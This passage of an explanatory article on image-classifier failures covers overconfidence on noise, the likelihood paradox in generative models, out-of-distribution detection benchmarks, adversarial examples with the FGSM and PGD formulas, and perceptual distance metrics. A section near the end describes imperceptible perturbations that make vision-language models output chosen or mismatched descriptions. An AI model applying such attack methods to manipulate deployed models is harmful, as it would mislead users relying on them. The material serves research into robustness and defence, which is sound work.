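A real picture can't move outwards along a ray forever. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, scaling them up soon pushes some past 1, which makes the picture invalid. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

They generated 10,000 pictures of uniform random noise and scaled up each picture's pixel values until a standard network labelled it with 99.9 per cent confidence. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network and 1.5 for a digit network. To test valid pictures, they then clipped the pixel values back into the valid range. On CIFAR-10, 99.9 per cent of the clipped pictures still got more than 95 per cent confidence, and the share was at least 98.7 per cent on all four datasets tested.

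After multiplication by 8.1, clipping sets nearly nine in ten of the values in these pictures to the maximum, since it affects every value that was originally above about 0.12. The result is an almost white picture with scattered coloured specks, similar to the sparse fooling images on a white canvas. The experiment shows that networks are confident about some valid pictures of nothing, but the theorem alone doesn't explain why, because the clipped pictures are no longer on their original rays.

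### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over all labels for those images. They made the noise from random values or from photographs with their pixels shuffled, then blurred it and restored the contrast.

For CIFAR-10, this cut mean confidence on noise from 82.5 to 10 per cent, the lowest possible value with ten labels. It also helped with some pictures that were not noise, cutting mean confidence on house numbers from 80 to 32.7 per cent. But when they searched near each noise picture for the one with the highest confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.3, mean confidence on the pictures they found was 98.5 per cent.

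Their final method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), adds this search to training. For each noise picture, the algorithm takes 40 gradient steps towards the nearby picture that gets the highest confidence, and trains the network to give low confidence on the result. The test used a stronger search with 200 steps. The table gives mean confidence, in per cent, for two CIFAR-10 networks.

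| Pictures | Standard training | ACET |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 |
| Worst noise the search found | 100.0 | 11.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0 | 26.3 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| ImageNet photographs, similar categories removed | 75.7 | 74.4 |

The error rate on real photographs fell from 8.87 to 8.44 per cent on CIFAR-10, while the error rate on digits rose from 0.51 to 0.66 per cent. ACET worked much better against noise than Nguyen and colleagues' method of adding a "fooling image" label and retraining did on digits, perhaps because ACET repeats the search throughout training. But the test used the same type of noise and the same maximum change as the training, so it doesn't show how the network would respond to a search that starts from something else, such as a regular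 pattern.

ACET made almost no difference to confidence on three of the four collections of unfamiliar photographs. These three share the general look of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, and confidence on them stayed around 75 per cent. Confidence dropped sharply on the fourth collection, house numbers, which look very unlike CIFAR-10 pictures. When a digit network was shown handwritten letters, ACET lowered its confidence only from 82.1 to 75.2 per cent.

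The theorem still applies because ACET leaves the network's design unchanged. With ACET, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9 per cent confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. On house numbers, the network still gave about half of the scaled and clipped noise pictures more than 95 per cent confidence.

### Asking how likely the picture is

By 2018, generative models could handle small photographs, so researchers could test the suggestion that p(image) could be used to detect strange inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then used it to compute p(image) for pictures of house numbers. Glow is a flow model, which converts a picture into simple random noise through reversible steps, so it can compute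 p(image) exactly.

The scores are in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, and a lower score means a more likely picture. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and pictures of house numbers averaged 2.389. The model had never been trained on house numbers, but it assigned them a far higher probability than the kind of picture it was trained on. A gap of 1.075 bits over 3,072 colour values comes to about 3,300 bits, so p(image) was typically higher for house numbers by a factor of around 2^3,300.

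The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on digits, and with two other types of generative model. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow didn't help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher probability than house numbers. Pictures of a single flat colour scored best of all, at 0.589 bits for the CIFAR-10 model, so a filter that rejected pictures with a low p(image) would have accepted them.

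Part of the explanation is that p(image) is a density, which measures probability per unit of volume, not probability itself. A tiny region can therefore have a huge density and still contain almost none of the probability. For example, a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, is densest at its centre. But almost all random samples from it land about 55 units from the centre, because small deviations in thousands of directions add up.

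Nalisnick and colleagues think house numbers get high density for a similar reason. Images of house numbers have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. An approximate calculation for a simplified version of Glow predicts that the less varied collection will get the higher density, whatever weights the model has learned. To check this, the team made pictures greyer, which reduces variation, and the density went up.

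Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) relate the problem to intrinsic dimension in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. They imagine a model in three dimensions that places nearly all its probability on a thin sheet and the rest on a thin thread elsewhere. Suppose the thread gets 0.1 per cent of the probability, and both shapes are 10,000 times as long as they are thick. The thread is thin in one more direction than the sheet, so its volume is 10,000 times smaller and its probability density is about ten times higher, even though only one sample in 1,000 would come from it. Simple pictures such as digits are like the thread because they vary in fewer ways than photographs.

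This explains how a model can give a high density to pictures unlike its training images without generating them, but not why house numbers in particular get the extra density. For that, Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier work on flow models, which found that these models learn much more about how neighbouring pixels relate than about what the picture shows. House numbers and photographs share these local patterns. Kamkari and colleagues also built a detector that accepts a picture only if both its density and its estimated local dimension are high. It matched or beat other methods that used the same generative models.

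Researchers don't agree on a full explanation. *Resultant* (2024) lists several proposals, including one based on how simple a picture is, but still calls the fundamental reasons unresolved. Work on the problem continues, as in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

A perfect density model might not be enough either. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with single numbers instead of pictures. Familiar values come from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign ones from a bell curve centred on 2. A correct model of the familiar values gives 0.5 a higher density than −1, even though 0.5 is much more likely to be foreign because foreign values lie further to the right. The model that best separates the two groups would be centred far to the left and would describe the familiar values terribly.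 Detection depends on how likely an input is under the foreign source compared with the familiar one, and p(image) gives only the likelihood under the familiar source.

### Detecting unfamiliar pictures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers call the task of detecting unfamiliar pictures out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores each picture and rejects those below a threshold. The usual test sets the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar pictures get through, then measures the false-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar pictures that also get through. A detector that scored pictures at random would have a false-positive rate of 95 per cent.

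The simplest detector scores a picture by the classifier's own confidence. Other detectors use the features the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis method, for example, measures how far a picture's features lie from the average for each category, adjusted for how much the features normally vary.

Li and colleagues argue that neither approach can be reliable, for much the same reason that Nguyen and colleagues gave for fooling images. If an airplane has some of the features that separate cats from dogs, a network trained on cats and dogs may label it confidently, and the airplane's features may look ordinary too. To show this, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis method could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. It ranked a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random dog only 53.7 per cent of the time, when guessing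 would give 50 per cent. Across 14 ImageNet networks, detectors based on the logits failed to flag more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar pictures on average.

Adding a label for "anything else" helped only with images that resembled the examples used to train that label. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network then rejected bottles and cans but often accepted hamsters and mice. Training a network to give low confidence on a large collection of unfamiliar photographs improved detection on most tests, but it cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects that looked different from usual, for instance because of noise.

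Larger networks and more training data help, but many older benchmarks measured progress poorly because they included objects the networks had been trained to recognise. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 pictures from each of a dozen collections that were supposed to contain nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In one popular collection of places, 59.5 per cent of the pictures contained an object from those categories. A better network was more likely to recognise the object, which the benchmark counted as a mistake.

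The hardest current test, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), contains 655 ImageNet photographs that the original labellers put in the wrong category and that belong in none of the 1,000 categories. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". With EVA02-L, a strong network, and the best of 21 detectors for each collection, the false-positive rate was 65 per cent on these photographs, compared with 1.2 to 48.2 per cent on 11 older collections. No combination of network and detector tested got below 51 per cent on the new collection.

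The best results came from models that compare pictures with text. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave these models thousands of extra names for things similar to the ImageNet categories, and the models rejected a picture if it matched the extra names better than the ImageNet names. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the objects in the test, the best model's false-positive rate fell to 6 per cent. The models could therefore distinguish the pictures but needed the right names to do so.

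People also find these pictures difficult, and annotators had to consult an AI-written description and a reverse image search to identify them. Even the easier benchmarks consist mostly of real photographs. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a standard set of tests in which the "far" category for ImageNet contains plants and animals, textures and everyday scenes. A low error rate on such a test is weak evidence of a low error rate on static or scattered dots.

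Bitterwolf and colleagues separately tested detectors on simple artificial images, including plain black, white and grey ones. The Mahalanobis method, which was the best detector for photographs when paired with one transformer, rejected all the plain images with that transformer but accepted all of them with a convolutional network called ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt's own confidence was low on these images, so a simple confidence threshold would have rejected them all. However, a search for fooling images selects pictures that raise the network's confidence, and nobody had selected these plain images that way.

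## Why can a change too small to see alter the label?

A classifier's score depends on every pixel, so tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the score. Random changes mostly cancel out, but an attacker can choose changes that all push the score in the same direction.

### The first adversarial images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give a picture x a chosen wrong label. They measured the size of r by its L2 distance, and every pixel value of the altered picture had to stay between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is too hard for a deep network, so they minimised a sum instead:

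c × (size of r) + J(x + r, wrong label)

J is the loss, which training normally reduces. Here it is low when the network gives the wrong label high confidence. The number c sets how heavily the search penalizes large changes, and the researchers tried different values to find a small change that still produced the wrong label. The search follows the gradient, as in one of the methods for making fooling images, but it starts from a photograph and has to stay close to it.

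AlexNet labelled photographs of quite different things "ostrich" after a typical (root-mean-square) change of 0.0065 per pixel value, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. Networks trained on MNIST digits needed a change of about 0.06. Random noise was far less effective. With noise of standard deviation 1, people could hardly read the digits, yet a network still labelled 51 per cent of them correctly.

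The altered pictures also misled networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit collection. When they enlarged the changes made for one network to a typical size of 0.1, the other network got 43 per cent of the pictures wrong, compared with less than 3 per cent for random noise of that size. The mistakes therefore can't all be quirks of one training set. One proposed explanation is that both networks learn the same faint but real patterns.

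Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples fill tiny pockets scattered throughout image space, like the rational numbers among the real numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so random tests would never reveal a mistake, even though there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number tested. The analogy shows how a classifier can be highly accurate and still make errors close to every test input, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

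### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation, based on weighted sums. Suppose a score is w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n, and the attacker may change each pixel value by at most e. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. Each pixel value then contributes e times the size of its weight, so the total shift is

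e × (|w_1| + … + |w_n|) = e × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight. The largest change to any single pixel value stays at e however many there are, but the shift grows with their number.

An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and every value changes by a single brightness step (1/255) in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9.

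If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, about half the contributions raise the score and half lower it. The shift is then zero on average, and its typical size is e × m × √n, because the variances of independent contributions add. That gives 0.015, which is √n, or about 388, times smaller than the aligned shift.

Suppose the score is the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog", and a photograph of a cat scores 2. With only these two labels, the confidence in "cat" is 88 per cent. An aligned change lowers the score to −3.9 and the confidence to 2 per cent, so the label becomes "dog". A random change of the same size typically alters the confidence by less than 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary noise usually leaves the label unchanged because, with random signs, each pixel value would typically have to change by 388 brightness steps to shift the score by 5.9, which is more than the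 whole range from black to white.

The same factor appears in deep networks. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise has to be about √n times as long as the smallest change that alters the label, provided the boundary between the labels is nearly flat. If an attacker can choose the change freely, but only within k random directions, the required length should be √(n/k) times the minimum. They tested this with k between a quarter and a hundredth of n, on two networks for ImageNet and others for digits and CIFAR-10. The average length was within 10 per cent of the prediction in every case.

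An attacker doesn't need control over every direction in which an image can change. With control over a hundredth of them, the attacker needs a change only ten times as long as the smallest one that would alter the label. Fawzi and colleagues hid a faint mixture of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph, and the network labelled it "pineapple".

### One step along the gradient

A deep network is not a single weighted sum, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient of the cost in place of the weights:

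x_adv = x + e × sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label and ∇_x J is the gradient of the cost with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full e. This method, called the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient only once, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run a long search for each picture.

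In the best-known example, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a change of 0.007 in each pixel value, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. The table gives results on two standard test sets, including the average confidence in the wrong labels.

| Network | Pictures | e | Error | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
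| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so people can see it on the digits. They can still read the digits because each pixel essentially records ink or no ink. These results therefore show that the method works, but not that the change can be invisible.

If random changes cancel out, training on them should give little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. It still got 86.2 per cent of the adversarial digits wrong, compared with 89.4 per cent for the ordinary network. When they varied e for one digit, the logits changed in nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of e, which fits broad regions of error better than scattered pockets.

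### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin object that although the shift in the score may grow with the number of pixels, the score itself can grow too. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, once on the original 28 by 28 pixel images and once on copies enlarged to 200 by 200. The error rate was 2.7 per cent both times. To make the classifier mislabel 99 per cent of the test digits, they needed a change with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having 50 times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

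Tanay and Griffin also built two classes of picture on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives the left half weights near zero and the 5,000 pixels on the right roughly equal weights. Changing each of those pixels by 1/255 adds up to a large shift, but the scores of the two classes are 255 times as far apart as that. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to turn the right half mid-grey, which people can see. A linear classifier is therefore vulnerable only if it gives weight to many small details that barely differ between the classes. Linearity doesn't explain why a trained network would do that. Their explanation concerns the angle at which the boundary passes the photographs.

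Deep networks are also less linear than the explanation assumes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every point on a line through image space where a piecewise linear network switches from one weighted sum to another. Sotoudeh and Thakur applied it to the line between a picture and its fast-gradient-sign version. If the linear explanation were literally true, both images would lie in the same linear piece.

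Instead, the lines crossed many pieces. In an ordinary digit network, the median number of pieces per unit of distance was 1.36 times as high in the adversarial direction as in a random one. The pieces could still have had nearly the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the line. The gradients differed by more than 250 per cent on average. In networks trained to resist attacks, the lines crossed up to five times fewer pieces, so these networks were more linear than the ordinary ones.

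### What survives

A network's vulnerability depends on how steeply its output changes when many pixels change together. These results rule out the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are linear, since a perfectly flat function is also linear and no small change to the input can change its output.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested this version of the idea in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. For small e, the fast gradient sign method should raise the loss by about e times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different methods and attacked them with changes of at most 0.5 per cent of the pixel range. The average size of the gradient predicted almost exactly how vulnerable a network was, regardless of training method. A linear approximation is most likely to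 work for such small changes, so the result doesn't conflict with the bends that Sotoudeh and Thakur found.

They also corrected the arithmetic, which had treated m as fixed. Engineers normally start training with random weights whose typical size is 1/√n, which keeps signals from growing or fading. With m equal to 1/√n, the aligned shift e × m × n becomes e × √n. For one brightness step, this is about 0.2 for a 32-by-32 colour picture and 1.5 for an ImageNet picture. The network is still more vulnerable on larger pictures, but its vulnerability grows more slowly with size than the original argument suggested.

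To check whether this persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels. Vulnerability grew with √n, although accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same. The weights may explain why Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits gave a seemingly contradictory result. Their linear classifier's weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, so the useful signal grew along with the attacker's shift. With random weights, the contributions of an ordinary picture partly cancel, while the attacker's all add up. Training may leave some of that randomness in place. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained strongly against attacks, vulnerability stopped growing with picture size.

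Several proofs show that a network can be vulnerable before any training. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) considers networks with random weights and layers that get narrower. For most of these networks and most inputs, a change 1/√n times the length of the input, up to a constant factor, can alter the label, where n is the number of values in the input. Following the gradient in small steps will find this change. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one step is enough for networks with one hidden layer, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends this to deeper networks. The proofs explain why such changes are easy to find, but they don't cover trained networks.

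Attacks that recalculate the gradient after each of many small steps work better than attacks that take a single step. If the score were exactly linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere, so one step would already be the best possible attack. Linearity therefore can't explain why the extra steps help.

### Training against the worst change

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried to make networks resistant to adversarial examples by training on them. At every stage of training, they generated new examples for the current network and weighted them equally with the clean digits. The error rate on fast-gradient-sign digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. The network's average confidence on the digits it still misclassified was 81.4 per cent.

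Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this approach into a general problem:

minimise over θ: the average over all pictures of [ maximum over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that alter no pixel value by more than e. The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), while the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low (the outer minimum). Researchers call this a min-max problem, and adversarial training is the practical attempt to solve it.

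For a weighted sum with two labels, the inner problem can be solved exactly. The worst change reduces the gap in favour of the correct label by e × m × n. In the example above, the reduction was 5.9, so training treats a cat photograph with a gap of 2 as if the gap were −3.9. The defender can widen the gap or shrink the weights on pixels that contribute little to it.

A deep network has no such formula. Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst change with projected gradient descent, which works like this:

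1. Start from a random point within the allowed distance of the picture.
2. Take a small fast-gradient-sign step that raises the cost.
3. If any pixel value is now more than e from the original, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train the network to give the resulting picture its original label.

This search isn't guaranteed to find the worst change. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that other attacks based on gradients wouldn't do much better. A different kind of attack might still find worse changes, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true one.

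Mądry and colleagues' best networks labelled 89 per cent of digits correctly under the strongest attacks they tried, with changes of up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, they labelled 46 per cent correctly. Later methods have raised that figure, but Salvatore and colleagues note that networks are still far less robust than human vision. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to label clean pictures, because the boundary has to avoid every image within the allowed distance of each picture. The ACET method for lowering confidence on noise has the same two-part structure as their training method.

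### Vision-language models

Faint changes still mislead models that describe pictures in sentences. In *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used changes they describe as imperceptible to make four open models produce sentences chosen in advance.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested four other open models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They altered the photographs and asked each model to describe each one in a sentence. A separate language model then judged whether the description still matched the original one. With changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value, or about 13 brightness steps, 93 to 99.8 per cent of the descriptions no longer matched, depending on the model.

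It was much harder to make a model describe a specific different picture. Zini and colleagues paired the photographs at random, so an attack might have to make a model describe a photograph of a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. With the same limit on the size of the change, this worked 41 per cent of the time on Granite-Vision, 26 per cent on FastVLM, 9 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and 2 per cent on Phi-3.5-Vision. Allowing changes four times as large raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL to 25 per cent but didn't help against Phi-3.5-Vision. These models have between about 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the attackers had access to their weights, so the success rates may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

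## Does distance between images match how similar they look?

An adversarial example is supposed to look the same to people as the original picture. Researchers can't ask people about every picture, so they limit the distance between the altered picture and the original instead. Most use an Lp distance, which combines the differences between the two pictures, x and y, value by value:

Lp(x, y) = (|x_1 − y_1|^p + … + |x_n − y_n|^p)^(1/p)

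The number p sets how much large differences count compared with small ones. Three versions are common:

- L0 is the number of values that differ. The formula above doesn't work for p = 0, so L0 has its own definition. Some papers count pixels instead of colour values.
- L2 = √((x_1 − y_1)² + … + (x_n − y_n)²), the straight-line distance between two points in image space.
- L∞ = max(|x_1 − y_1|, …, |x_n − y_n|), the largest single difference.

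### Equal distances, different pictures

Suppose someone alters a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1. They could brighten every value by 8/255, add 8/255 to some values and subtract it from others at random, or turn a black block of 7 by 7 pixels white. The table gives each altered image's distance from the original, assuming no value leaves the valid range.

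| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value brightened by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.03 |
| Random pattern of plus or minus 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.03 |
| 7 × 7 block turned from black to white | 147 | 12.1 | 1 |
| Fine stripes shifted by one pixel | 150,528 | 388 | 1 |

The L2 distance is almost the same for the brightening, the random pattern and the white block. But the brightening makes the photograph look slightly lighter, the random pattern makes it grainy, and the block stands out at once. The block is the smallest of the three changes by L0 and the largest by L∞. None of the three distances distinguishes the brightening from the random pattern.

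The last row is for a picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting it sideways by one pixel swaps black and white at every pixel. No two pictures of this size can be further apart in L2, yet few people would notice the shift on an ordinary screen.

Photographs can also look alike but be far apart in L2 distance. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) examined two 32-by-32-pixel photographs that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. A network labelled the altered dog "cat" and the altered horse "truck". The altered photographs were at least 15.8 from the originals in L2 distance, out of a possible 55.4, and about 98 per cent of the pixel values had changed. Training a network to resist changes within a small Lp distance didn't protect it from rotations and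 shifts like these.

### Why researchers used these distances anyway

Goodfellow and colleagues based their case for L∞ on the limited precision of digital pictures, which often store each colour value in 8 bits and so discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier therefore should not respond to a change that is smaller than this at every pixel. But this argument only justifies limits below one brightness step, and experiments often allow much larger changes. Tanay and Griffin call the choice of L∞ reasonable but arbitrary, because what people see also depends on how many pixels change.

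Goodfellow notes that Lp distances are also easy to implement and to study mathematically. With an L∞ limit, for example, the worst change to a weighted sum has a one-line formula, and projected gradient descent can return to the allowed range by clipping each value.

L∞ has a further advantage for handwritten digits. Goodfellow found a 7 and a 9 that were 3.21 apart in L2. Adding or subtracting 0.25 at each of a digit's 784 pixels gives an L2 distance of 7, but people can still read the digit. An L2 limit loose enough to allow this noise would also allow that 7 to be changed into the 9. In L∞, the noisy copy is 0.25 from the original, while the 7 and the 9 are 0.996 apart.

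Many researchers used Lp distances without giving a reason of their own. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used these distances. Of those 27, about 20 per cent assumed without evidence that the distances matched human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

### Asking people what the picture shows

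Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, limited L0, the number of pixels changed. Their attack turned chosen pixels in an image of a digit fully white. It produced the intended wrong label 97 per cent of the time and changed an average of about 32 of the 784 pixels.

They then showed digits to 349 people online and asked whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one. People correctly named 95.3 per cent of the unaltered digits and about 90 per cent of those in which the attack had changed less than 14.29 per cent of the pixels, but only 71 per cent of those in which it had changed more.

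Papernot and colleagues conclude that people cannot perceive the changes below this limit. Their test doesn't show that, because someone can easily read a 7 with white specks around it and still see the specks.

Sharif and colleagues tested whether every change within a limit is harmless. They recruited 399 people for three studies, one for each distance measure. Each person saw only one kind of picture: clean, altered to fool a network, or altered to fool both the network and people. They chose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures.

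A team member made the misleading digits by hand, editing as few pixels as possible. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers guided the attack with SSIM, a score of visual similarity. They kept the score high when they wanted people to see the same object and low when they wanted to mislead people. The table shows how often people chose the correct label, in per cent.

| Distance from the original | Clean | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
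|---|---|---|---|
| L0: 4 to 5 per cent of a digit's pixels | 95 | 97 | 3 |
| L2: 6, on CIFAR-10 | 93 | 89 | 57 |
| L∞: 0.1, on CIFAR-10 | 91 | 79 | 36 |

The result is clearest for digits. Changing the same number of pixels could leave a digit readable or turn it into a different one, and people were confident of their answers in both cases. They were much less confident about the misleading photographs, so many of their mistakes there were probably guesses at a spoiled picture.

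The limits for photographs were high. At this image size, an L2 distance of 6 means a typical change of 28 brightness steps per value, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 allows changes of up to about 25, compared with the 8 that Mądry and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might make it impossible to mislead people, but say it might also stop real attacks from working. They also point out that an attack can produce faint changes even when its limit allows obvious ones.

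### Asking people when they notice a change

Sen and colleagues measured visibility more directly. They showed people a 299-by-299-pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. Each press of the right arrow key made a change to the photograph slightly stronger, and the left arrow key undid it. People submitted the picture when the change became just noticeable. The study tested ten types of change, including two adversarial patterns. The analysis includes only the 42 of 68 participants who passed all four attention checks.

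If a distance measure matches perception, all just-noticeably changed versions of the same photograph should be equally far from the original. The table shows the median strength, in brightness steps, at which people noticed a change.

| Photograph | Changed values | Median strength |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red, at 288 scattered pixels | 62 |
| Cat | Red, at 288 pixels around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | Red, at 288 scattered pixels | 57.5 |
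| Panda | All three colours, at 96 scattered pixels | 31 |
| Panda | All colours, in a square of 101 × 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | All colours, in the whole picture | 9.5 |

The results for the cat show that no Lp distance matches how similar images look to people. If s values each change by a, the distance is a × s^(1/p) for any p above zero. Both cases changed 288 values, so if such a distance matched perception, people would have noticed both changes at the same strength, but they noticed the change around the eyes at a much lower one. An Lp distance treats all pixels alike, whereas people pay more attention to some than to others. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives edges and other eye-catching regions as further examples.

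The panda results fit an Lp distance even less well. People needed a stronger change to notice it when it covered the whole picture than when it covered only one square. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

The experiment also suggests that common limits on the size of a change allow visible changes. At the median, people noticed an adversarial pattern on the macaw at an L2 distance of 1,049 brightness steps, which is a typical change of 2 steps in each of the image's 268,203 values. They noticed a fast-gradient-sign pattern on the panda at about 4 steps. Many experiments allow 8 steps, though their viewers usually can't switch back and forth between the altered picture and the original, and switching makes changes much easier to spot.

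Of all the measures tested, the L3 distance varied least across the just-noticeable pictures. This only weakly supports using L3, because it still varied a lot and the comparison used only three photographs. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), people selected the pictures that looked most like an original, and these were not always the ones with the smallest L1 distances, where L1 is the sum of all the differences.

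### From squared error to SSIM

Engineers who work on compression or photo restoration also need to know how different two pictures look. They traditionally use the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between values. MSE is the squared L2 distance divided by n, so for pictures of the same size it always gives the same ranking as L2. In the photograph example, the brightening, the random pattern and the white block all have an MSE of about 0.001.

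Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, say that mean squared error performs poorly as a visual metric, but they don't advise people to abandon it or to switch blindly to another measure.

The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of two pictures in three ways and multiplies the results:

SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + C1) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C1)] × [(2σ_x σ_y + C2) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C2)] × [(σ_xy + C3) / (σ_x σ_y + C3)]

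Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ is the standard deviation, which measures contrast, and σ_xy is the covariance, which measures how closely the two patterns rise and fall together. The constants C1, C2 and C3 prevent division by numbers close to zero. A score of 1 means the windows are identical, and the score for a whole picture is the average over its windows.

SSIM does distinguish the brightening from the random pattern. Brightening a window by 8/255 changes only the brightness factor, and if the window's average brightness is 0.5, the score is 0.998. The random pattern barely changes the average brightness, but it disturbs the window's contrast and structure. In a fairly smooth window with a standard deviation of 0.05, it lowers the score to about 0.84, ignoring the constants.

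The white block shows a weakness of averaging. With windows of 7 by 7 pixels, only 169 of the 47,524 windows touch the block. Even if all 169 score zero, the whole picture scores 0.996, almost the same as the brightened picture.

Sharif and colleagues found other failures. The slightly rotated horse had an SSIM score of only 0.36. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, and two portraits scored 0.95 although one had another person's face. Noisy copies of the originals scored lower, at 0.77 and 0.87, although they still showed the same animal and person.

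### Measuring distance inside a network

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, compared pictures by the features that a trained network computes from them. Their metric is called LPIPS, for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity. It runs both pictures through the network and calculates

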